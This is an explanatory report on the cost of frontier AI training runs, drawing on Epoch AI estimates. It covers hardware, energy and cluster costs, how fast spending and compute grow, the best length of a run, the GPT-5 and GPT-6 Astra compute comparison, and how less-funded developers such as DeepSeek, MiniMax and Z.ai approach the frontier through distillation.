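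Their upper limit of 4 now looks low. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on R&D compute as on final training runs, although the R&D figure covers all the company's research, not just the development of one model.

### What GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra cost

OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, was the most expensive of the publicly announced models, at $40 million for hardware and energy. Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, cost $30 million. Both figures cover only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-4's hardware cost was about $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3 less than three years earlier.

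On average across models, accelerators made up 44% of the final training run's cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17%, and energy 9%. Cottier and colleagues had to assume the network's share.

In the full development method, research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the total cost, all hardware for 47 to 64%, and energy for only 2 to 6%. Excluding employees' equity, staff accounted for a third or less. The staff share was highest for Gemini Ultra, at 49%, partly because Google makes its own TPUs and gets them cheaply. Gemini's report also listed 941 contributors, many of whom probably did very little of the work, compared with 284 for GPT-4.

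Energy is a small part of the cost, even though these runs need a lot of power. Training Gemini Ultra took about 35 megawatts, according to *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary of the same research.

All three methods leave out the costs of the data center's building, its operating staff and buying training data. Buildings and power equipment have become a large expense. In an estimate listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center.

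### How fast the cost is rising

From 2016 to 2023, the amortised cost of a frontier run grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The rental method gave almost the same rate, 2.5-fold. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose costs are less certain, growth was about threefold a year. Because the two methods agree, the growth rate is more reliable than the cost estimate for any single model.

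Cottier and colleagues projected from this trend that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. But Epoch AI's middle estimate for the cost of training GPT-4.5, probably OpenAI's largest run that year, was $390 million.

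xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, cost more. Epoch AI estimated that it took 246 million H100-hours and calculated the cost in two ways. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour would have cost $490 million. Charging for the loss of the hardware's value plus electricity also gave $490 million. Cottier and colleagues had found a twofold gap between these methods, and it probably closed because Epoch assumed a rent well below what large clouds had charged for earlier chips.

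Electricity is a minor part of the cost. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch multiplied this by 2.03 for the other equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power losses, then took three quarters of the result because chips rarely run at full power. That works out to about 310 gigawatt-hours for the whole run. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5 to 13% of the total.

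Both cost estimates start from the same figure of 246 million H100-hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm the size of the run. Epoch AI inferred that figure from vague public statements by xAI. It separately estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would require 57% utilisation over those chip-hours if the training was in 16-bit format. Either xAI did much of the work in a faster number format, or the chip-hour or FLOP estimate is inaccurate.

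Grok 4 cost about 12 times as much to train as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier. That is growth of roughly 2.9-fold a year, faster than the earlier trend. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing even faster, at 3.5-fold a year, while the computation used to train frontier language models had been growing fivefold a year. Better chips account for most of the difference, because they deliver about 49% more computing power per dollar each year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2.

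Public estimates have grown more slowly than this rate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch's database, tracks the cost of the most expensive run to date. In July 2026 the record was only about ten times GPT-4's cost, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. At the older growth rate of 2.4 times a year, it would have reached about $740 million.

The chart more likely shows no run more expensive than Grok 4 after its release because information is missing than because costs stopped rising. It includes a model only if Epoch has enough data to estimate its cost, and OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026. If costs kept growing 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, the most expensive run in early December 2026 would cost between $1.7 billion and $2.8 billion. By comparison, the rough estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2026 was $2.5 billion.

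### The price of the whole cluster

Buying the hardware for a run costs far more than the run itself. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's cluster cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the $40 million they attribute to the run (its amortised cost). For other models, the purchase price was 10 to 100 times the amortised cost.

The size of the gap follows from their formula, which charges 32% of the hardware's value for a full year of use. A 100-day run lasts 27% of a year, so its hardware charge is about 9% of the cluster's value. Even with new chips, the cluster costs about 11 times as much as that charge. If the chips are a year old when the run starts, they have lost 28% of their value and the ratio rises to 16.

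A cluster for the $1 billion run on 208,000 H100s would also cost far more than the run itself, about $10.4 billion. This estimate uses the price of the data center that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, which cost about $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each, according to Epoch AI.

The owner must spend nearly all of this before training starts. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center takes $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI. Leaving it idle saves very little, so the owner needs tenants for several years and usually will not build a cluster for a customer who wants it for only 100 days.

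A developer that rents may therefore have to pay for much more than the run. If it can get 208,000 H100s only by signing a one-year contract, it owes $3.65 billion at $2 an hour, or $4.3 billion at the March 2026 price. The 100-day run takes up just over a quarter of the contract, and the developer needs enough experiments, later models or customers to use the chips for the other nine months.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

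The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, for about $5.6 million. Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, which compares the costs of well-known models, says that this figure is disputed and that leading models can cost $100 million or more.

DeepSeek used the rental method. It counted 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour.

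The reported number of chip-hours is plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do this in the reported chip-hours, the chips had to average about 33% of their top speed with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the top speed is twice as high, so about 17% of that speed was enough. Other developers have achieved similar rates.

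The dispute is therefore mostly about what the figure covers. DeepSeek's technical report says that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's R&D compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $46 million.

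DeepSeek also needed 2,048 chips, which it used for about eight weeks to train V3. At $50,000 per chip, including servers, network and building, that cluster would cost about $100 million, or 18 times the run's reported price of $5.6 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that all the servers available to DeepSeek had cost about $1.6 billion. That sum covers years of research, several models and services for customers, so it is far too high as a cost for V3 alone. The $5.6 million is also far too low as a measure of DeepSeek's budget.

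Many comparisons in the press set the cost of DeepSeek's single run against the entire spending of US companies. Amodei argued in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable model from the previous year, for a few tens of millions of dollars. On his figures, V3 was several times cheaper to train, not hundreds of times. Amodei heads a competitor and had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement, but he was comparing one run with another.

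The price of a run can be even more misleading when the developer starts from someone else's model. Visual Capitalist gives a cost of $6 for s1, a model by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington. They briefly trained a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 worked examples, and the $6 excludes everything Alibaba spent.

DeepSeek's figure is also a poor guide to the cost of a run in 2026, because developers now do much more reinforcement learning. After pretraining V3 and training it on long documents, DeepSeek used only about 5,000 more chip-hours on it. Pretraining Reflection AI's Beam took almost exactly as much computation as pretraining V3, but Beam's main reinforcement learning campaign then used about 7 million chip-hours on much faster chips. If those chips cost $4 an hour each, pretraining cost about $13 million and the campaign about $28 million.

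## How funding limits the size of a single training run

Only a small part of a developer's compute spending goes to final training runs, because customers and experiments use most of it. Multiplying three numbers gives a rough ceiling on what a developer can spend on final runs in a year:

Spending on final runs = yearly compute spending × R&D share × final runs' share of R&D

For OpenAI in 2024, the formula gives $7 billion × 5/7 × 0.1, or about $0.5 billion. GPT-4.5 cost roughly $390 million, about four fifths of that amount. The result matches Epoch AI's estimate for that year's final runs, but the match doesn't independently test the formula because the 10% share comes from the same estimate.

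The ceiling applies only if the developer divides its budget in the usual way. OpenAI could have put all $5 billion of its 2024 R&D compute into one run, ten times what it spent on all its final runs combined. But then it would have had none left to test the design beforehand or develop other models.

### What $50 billion a year could pay for

If OpenAI divided its $50 billion budget for 2026 as it divided its 2024 budget, with about 70% going to R&D and a tenth of that to final training runs, it would have $3.5 billion for final runs. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, as in the earlier example of a $1 billion run, that would buy about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is five times the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate.

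Both shares have probably changed since 2024. Inference has grown faster than R&D, which took only half to two thirds of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The share spent on final runs could have moved in either direction, because reinforcement learning has made both final runs and experiments more expensive. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

| R&D share of $50 billion | Final runs' share of R&D | Spending on final runs | Computation |
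|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | $3.5 billion | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 50% | 10% | $2.5 billion | 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 50% | 5% | $1.25 billion | 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 50% | 20% | $5.0 billion | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

A dollar spent on reinforcement learning also buys fewer FLOP than one spent on pretraining, because the chips spend much of their time generating text, which uses less of their capacity. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix, much lower than for pretraining. If half of the $3.5 billion went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the total would fall from 2.5 × 10^27 to about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

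Anthropic probably can't spend as much as OpenAI on a single training run. Its compute spending reached almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The earlier estimates of its inference costs leave 29% to 47% of that for research and other infrastructure. If a tenth of the remainder goes to final training runs, that is $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion a year.

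### Why a longer run doesn't get around the limit

A developer with too few chips for a large run could train on them for longer. If it rents the chips, this saves no money, because it pays for the same number of chip-hours. If it owns them, it can train for longer without buying more, but the run uses up more of the hardware's useful life and keeps the chips from other work.

A very long run also falls behind runs that start later. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer with a fixed chip budget and a fixed date by which the model must be ready. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, but waiting lets the developer buy better chips for the same money.

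Suppose the computation that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run that starts at time *S* and ends at the deadline *T* then achieves a total proportional to

e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

Starting a training run later gives it better chips but less time to use them. The total computation is greatest when the run's length, *T* − *S*, equals 1/*g*, where *g* is the yearly rate at which chips improve, so faster improvement makes the best run shorter. Sevilla and colleagues estimate this rate at 0.281 for hardware, which gives a best length of about 3.6 years.

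Training methods also improve, and a developer largely settles on its method when the run begins, so a later run can use better methods as well as better chips. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation, assuming that each year better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds and hardware improves 1.35-fold. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and 1/1.4 of a year is 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the growth rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

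Rising budgets could further shorten the best length for a training run, since a developer that waits to start has more money to spend. Using the growth rates available in 2022, including those for investment, Sevilla and colleagues calculated a best length of 6.5 months. This assumes that the developer can't add chips once training has started. In a calculation added in May 2026, they assumed that it could spend new money on chips during the run, and the best length rose to 10.2 months.

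A developer loses little by missing the best length by several months, but it gains nothing from training for years. At a rate of 1.4, a run of six months or a year achieves about 94% of what the best run does, a 100-day run about 71%, and a two-year run less than half.

Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition limits the length of training runs much as a fixed deadline would, even if developers rarely have one and would often wait longer for a better model. When many laboratories start runs at different times, the laboratory whose run is closest to the best length will have the largest model in any given quarter. They also expect practical problems to favour shorter runs. Meta's engineers, for example, could not train OPT-175B for more than a day or two at a time before a failure needed their attention.

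The argument is weaker for a developer that rents a small part of a cloud company's capacity. Such a developer can wait until shortly before its deadline and then rent a very large number of chips for a short time. A frontier developer usually can't do this, because its run needs a large share of any supplier's connected chips.

Training methods can quickly become outdated. GPT-4.5's pretraining probably ended in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released its first reasoning model and made much cheaper improvements possible. By the time GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, its training plan was out of date.

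Frontier training runs have become much longer. Ilya Sutskever thought in 2017 that a run should take seven to ten days, while GPT-4.5 probably took three to five and a half months. Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 language models that were each among the five largest at release. If that growth continued, runs would reach the best length around May 2027, though it could happen anytime between August 2025 and September 2029.

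In a forecast made with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI expects training runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20% a year through 2030, because developers want results soon enough to act on them. At that pace, the length of a run would take five to ten years to increase from 100 days to 8.6 months.

### Paying for many chips at once

Training runs have a practical time limit, so a developer with a large compute budget has to use many chips at once. At $2 per H100-hour, $3.5 billion buys 1.75 billion H100-hours. To use them in 100 days, the developer needs about 730,000 H100s, and even over 8.6 months it needs about 280,000. At $50,000 per chip, including the data center, the first cluster would cost $36 billion and the second $14 billion.

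A longer run can use a smaller cluster, which reduces the capital needed at the start but not the rent. Even the smaller cluster costs four times as much as the run, and someone has to pay for it before training begins. This favours developers that can commit money early, or whose suppliers will do so for them. OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data centers in January 2025, and the first OpenAI model known to have trained on more than 100,000 GPUs there came out 20 months later. A competitor that raised the same money in the summer of 2026 would have been too late to build a similar site for a model that year.

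### A larger model or more text

The developer must also balance model size against the amount of training text. Training takes about 6 × active parameters × tokens floating-point operations, so with a fixed computing budget, a model with twice as many active parameters can be trained on only half as much text.

A large model trained on too little text wastes some of its capacity, while a small model eventually gains little from more text. The best-known rule for balancing model size and training text, from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, is about 20 tokens per parameter. It applies to models that use all their parameters for every token.

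By this rule, the $1 billion run of 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP should train a model with 2.4 trillion parameters on 49 trillion tokens. For the same money, the developer could train a model half that size on 97 trillion tokens, if it could find enough good text. The smaller model would probably perform slightly worse, but each answer would take half as much computation.

This saving matters for a model with many users. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, while reading or producing a token during inference takes about two. Inference therefore needs more computation than training once the model has handled three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the larger model in the example, this happens after about 146 trillion tokens. If a developer expects more use than that, it makes sense to train a smaller model on more text than the rule suggests.

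Reflection AI trained Beam on about 1,000 tokens for each active parameter. This ratio is far above the one Hoffmann's rule recommends, but the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Beam uses only a small part of its parameters for any one token, and the best ratio for such models is different.

Reinforcement learning is another reason to keep the model small. The model has to make many attempts at each task, and a model half the size needs about half as much computation per attempt. With the same budget, the developer can then run about twice as many attempts, or twice as many experiments to find out which tasks and scoring rules work. The model must still be good enough to succeed at some of the tasks.

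A developer can also train a large model and use its answers to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run. This makes the size of a training run harder to define. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether the computation used to train the large model should also count toward the small one.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run on a larger budget

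Funding alone does not seem to determine the size of a training run. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was heading for about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024, but Epoch AI argues that GPT-5, released that August, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. Another such step would have meant about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, that run would have cost $1.4 billion, above the ceiling of a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 R&D compute spending, which was $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion.

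The run would also have taken too many of OpenAI's chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that the run needed at least 200,000, probably more. OpenAI would have had to give up around half its GPUs for three months, which the analyst called "pretty irresponsible", since it needed them for customers and experiments.

These limits explain why GPT-5 was not 100 times larger than GPT-4, but not why OpenAI made it smaller than GPT-4.5, which it had already paid for. Epoch AI gives several reasons for the smaller size.

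Most important, the later stages of training had become a much better use of compute. Until the autumn of 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which covers all later training, including reinforcement learning. With the new methods for reasoning models, tripling the small amount of post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining compute. Epoch estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million spent on the new methods. The tenfold figure is rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

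Applying the new methods at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have required more training tasks, which take time to design, and many more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also short of time because Anthropic's models were better at coding and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to run for customers, although Epoch doubts that this was decisive.

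On this account, OpenAI spent the extra money on experiments. If GPT-5 cost less than GPT-4.5's $390 million, it used under 5% of that year's R&D compute, whereas GPT-4.5 used about 8% of the previous year's.

The evidence for comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 is indirect because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 also seem inconsistent. Its middle estimate of chip-hours implies about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but its list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, marked as low-precision. The chip-hour estimate and the listed figure can both be right only if utilisation was about 10%. If the listed figure is correct, GPT-4.5 was a much smaller run than its cost suggests, and it is less likely that GPT-5 was even smaller.

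### Whether the forecast for GPT-6 held

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Relying on post-training saved compute only while post-training was a small part of the total, and that could not last. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would equal pretraining after eight months, and tripling it would then take almost as much compute as a large increase in pretraining. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips. Epoch was mainly unsure whether developers would have enough good text and enough tasks for reinforcement learning.

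OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company said the training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the GPUs were Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

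OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size or the number of FLOP used to train it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said only that training it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. But the number and type of chips are enough to test Epoch's forecast. At a B200's top speed and with equal utilisation, 100,000 B200s would match the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in about 34 days and the highest estimate in about 73, so the forecast almost certainly held.

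| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | February 2025 | August 2025 | September 2026 |
| Chips | 40,000–100,000 H100s (estimate) | Not disclosed | More than 100,000 Grace Blackwell |
| Length of the main run | 90–165 days (estimate) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Computation | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP if it took 100 days at 40% utilisation |
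| OpenAI's R&D compute that year | $5 billion (2024) | $8–9 billion (2025) | About $25 billion (2026), if half of all compute |

A 100-day run on 100,000 of these chips would cost about $1 billion at $4 an hour, well below the $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion that the formula allows for 2026. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company used the 100,000 GPUs for pretraining. The full cost of the final run also includes reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions large investments in both. The yearly total must also cover the other models that OpenAI releases.

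The next run could come much closer to the ceiling. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. A 100-day run on all of them would use about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP and cost $3.8 billion at the same price, slightly more than the $3.5 billion in the illustration.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The computation in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Epoch AI found that among the largest models from 2018 on, the number of chips rose 1.69-fold a year, chip speed 1.41-fold and training time 1.53-fold, while total training compute grew about 4.2-fold. The three rates multiply to slightly less than that because Epoch did not have all the data for every model.

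The three rates multiply, so their shares of the growth in training compute are calculated from their logarithms. More chips account for about 41% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

This calculation doesn't show how much of the growth came from higher spending, since a faster chip may also cost more. By Epoch's more recent rates, the cost of a run grew 3.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar grew 1.49-fold, which together give roughly 5.2-fold annual growth in the computing used per run. Part of the rise in cost came from longer runs. If duration grew 1.4-fold a year, spending per day of training grew 2.5-fold.

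| Source of growth | Growth per year | Approximate contribution |
|---|---|---|
| More spending per day of training | 2.5-fold | 55% |
| Longer runs | 1.4-fold | 20% |
| Cheaper computation | 1.49-fold | 25% |

About three quarters of the growth came from spending more on each run, on either more chips or more time. This share is approximate because the rates come from different sets of models and years.

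Developers' total budgets have grown at a similar pace. OpenAI's compute spending is rising threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI. If both companies kept dividing their budgets in the same way, and computation got cheaper at the usual rate, the largest run they could afford would grow 4.5- to 6-fold a year. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. GPT-5 departed from this trend, but over several years the size of training runs has kept up with the money available.

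If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.7-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold. To keep it growing 5.2-fold, developers would have to increase their spending per day of training 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The total cost of each run would then rise as fast as before, but the cost of the cluster, which someone must pay for in advance, would rise much faster. Epoch AI considers it possible that developers will build larger clusters to make up for the lost time, but also that training compute will grow more slowly.

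## Shortages of chips and power, and what smaller budgets achieve

In 2026 Anthropic could afford more computing than its suppliers would sell it. In the same period, several developers with far smaller budgets trained models close to the frontier. Funding therefore explains much, but not all, of what a developer can build.

### Anthropic's search for capacity

Anthropic sought more computing capacity than its large cloud partners were willing to provide, according to Parekh's summary of a Wall Street Journal report on its draft prospectus. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for more than three years of computing at that quarter's rate of spending. Zinner notes that by the end of June Anthropic had also drawn none of the $20 billion that Google had conditionally agreed to provide on request.

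Anthropic filled part of the gap with the expensive short-term computing it bought in the third quarter, but its customers still felt the shortage. Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of those limits depend on the plan a customer chose, so the survey doesn't measure the shortage alone.

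In April, OpenAI told investors that its larger computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A week later, Anthropic signed a deal for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon.

New contracts do little to relieve shortages for the first year or two. Some of the TPU capacity that Anthropic agreed to buy in 2026 will arrive only between 2028 and 2031, and in the meantime the company relies heavily on GPUs rented from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, points out that SpaceX could end those rentals before the replacements arrive. At full delivery they will cost about $37 billion a year, equal to four fifths of the $45.8 billion Anthropic expects to pay under its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027.

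Some of Anthropic's other suppliers are short of money. Patience reports that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline for a lease, and that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that nobody has yet found. A supplier's lack of funding can therefore leave a developer short of computing. Borrowing is expensive for suppliers without a guarantor like Broadcom. By November, unsecured bonds issued by CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, yielded around 15%, compared with 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom guaranteed.

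### What a large order has to wait for

An accelerator combines parts from several manufacturers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors for most accelerators. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base, with much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board allows. The step with the least capacity limits how many accelerators can be made, so making more processors doesn't help if there isn't enough memory.

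A new chip factory takes years to build and equip. Until it opens, a buyer can get more chips only by outbidding someone else, which mostly raises the price when all the bidders are rich. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its rivals for compute as "some of the world's largest and most well-capitalized technology companies".

The chips also need power. A data center of several hundred megawatts uses as much electricity as a city, so the grid operator has to study whether its network can carry the load. It may then need to build new lines and substations before connecting the site. Epoch AI points out that an empty piece of land is no substitute for a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment on order.

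For this reason, Anthropic and Fluidstack work with several developers that already control such sites, each with 168 to 430 megawatts. Former bitcoin miners such as TeraWulf and Cipher are useful partners because they had already secured large power connections for their own machines. Musk's xAI avoided part of the wait in Memphis by running gas turbines at its data center.

Many announced projects will never get this far. Parekh cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of planned US data-center capacity is credible.

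### How fast the supply is growing

A laboratory can increase its computing power faster than the world's total supply of AI compute grows only by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading laboratories used between 38% and 51% of it at the end of 2025. If all five grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI did in 2025, while the total kept tripling, they would be using all of the world's AI compute within two and a half to three and a half years. They would have to slow down before then, because search engines, advertising systems and thousands of other companies also use AI chips. If chip supply grows more slowly than in 2025, they will have to slow down sooner.

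A single training run depends more on the computing power of the largest data center than on the world total. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's computing power has grown roughly threefold a year since February 2025, more slowly than the computation used in frontier runs. Longer runs explain part of the difference, and developers could still use more of a large site. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, which had the computing power of about 230,000 H100s. That was 15% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest site, so the difficulty of building a big enough cluster evidently did not limit that run.

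Power could limit the largest training runs by 2030. In their joint forecast, Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest run of that year to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, over a hundred times as much as Google's Gemini Ultra needed in 2023. The upper figure is more than half the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers in late 2025. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the cluster would cost $200 billion to $800 billion. The developer could divide the run among several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, but it would then have to exchange data between them fast enough to keep the chips busy.

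### What MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek achieved

MiniMax and Z.ai together spent a little over $600 million a year on compute, assuming the parts of 2025 covered by their accounts were typical. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion in 2025, according to Parekh. MiniMax and Z.ai raised about $1.2 billion in total from their Hong Kong listings in January 2026, roughly 1% of what Anthropic received from its own listing and the accompanying private sale.

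Their models have nevertheless scored close to the leaders on some tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which measures how often a model can fix real software bugs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025. Three months later MiniMax's M2.5 scored 80.2% and Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 77.8%. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would cost about $10 million. xAI's Grok 4 used roughly 70 times as much computation.

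DeepSeek caught up quickly in reasoning, releasing its R1 model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that the additional training that turned its V3 model into R1 cost $294,000, on top of the $5.6 million it had reported for V3 itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a speculative guess of ten times as much for o1.

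The gap between the best Chinese and American models looks wider on a range of tests than on a single one. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best Chinese model trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026. The lag varied from four to 14 months.

### How they get by with less compute

A developer that already knows a method works can skip much of the search for it. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but disclosed only the outline of its design. Within about seven months a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, with roughly half the computation. It scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

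Developers also save money by starting from a model that another company has released for anyone to download, so they pay only for further training. That training often uses answers written by a stronger model, a technique loosely called distillation. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to write about 800,000 worked examples and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek's V3.

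The table shows how the results depended on the size of the model being trained. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| The same | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
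| The same | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| The same | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but only a little over a third of its score on AIME. Epoch AI found that compute savings also varied by benchmark, with several-fold savings on GPQA and more than hundredfold savings on MATH. Savings measured on one benchmark can therefore greatly overstate the general benefit.

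Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data, provides better evidence of how much distillation saves. It outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it reduced the number of tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's smaller models suggest a similar saving. GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

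Chinese developers can collect far more material than the worked examples DeepSeek used for Qwen. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens from the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic accuses it of extracting. That would be 25 times as much as DeepSeek used.

Even without copying anyone, a developer can reach last year's frontier more cheaply this year. By Epoch AI's growth rates, frontier runs grow about fivefold a year and better methods are worth another factor of three, so the leaders' effective training compute grows about 15-fold a year. At that rate a tenfold disadvantage amounts to about ten months:

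ln 10 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years

A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods would be about ten months behind. The measured lag of seven months corresponds to having slightly less than five times less compute, so copying and distillation may have compensated for about a twofold difference in compute. This estimate is rough because the seven months refers to the best Chinese model of the time, and companies such as Alibaba have larger budgets than MiniMax or Z.ai.

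### Whether copying cancels the advantage of more compute

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI argues that more efficient training does not necessarily help poorer developers catch up. It narrows a tenfold gap in compute only if it helps the poorer developer more. If both developers can train a given model with half the compute, the richer one still has ten times as much compute to use.

Developers with less money probably do not have an advantage in original research. A small developer has reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and it loses less when one fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some improvements produce larger gains in larger models. Richer developers can also offer researchers higher salaries. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Companies with plenty of compute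 developed both modern language models and reasoning models.

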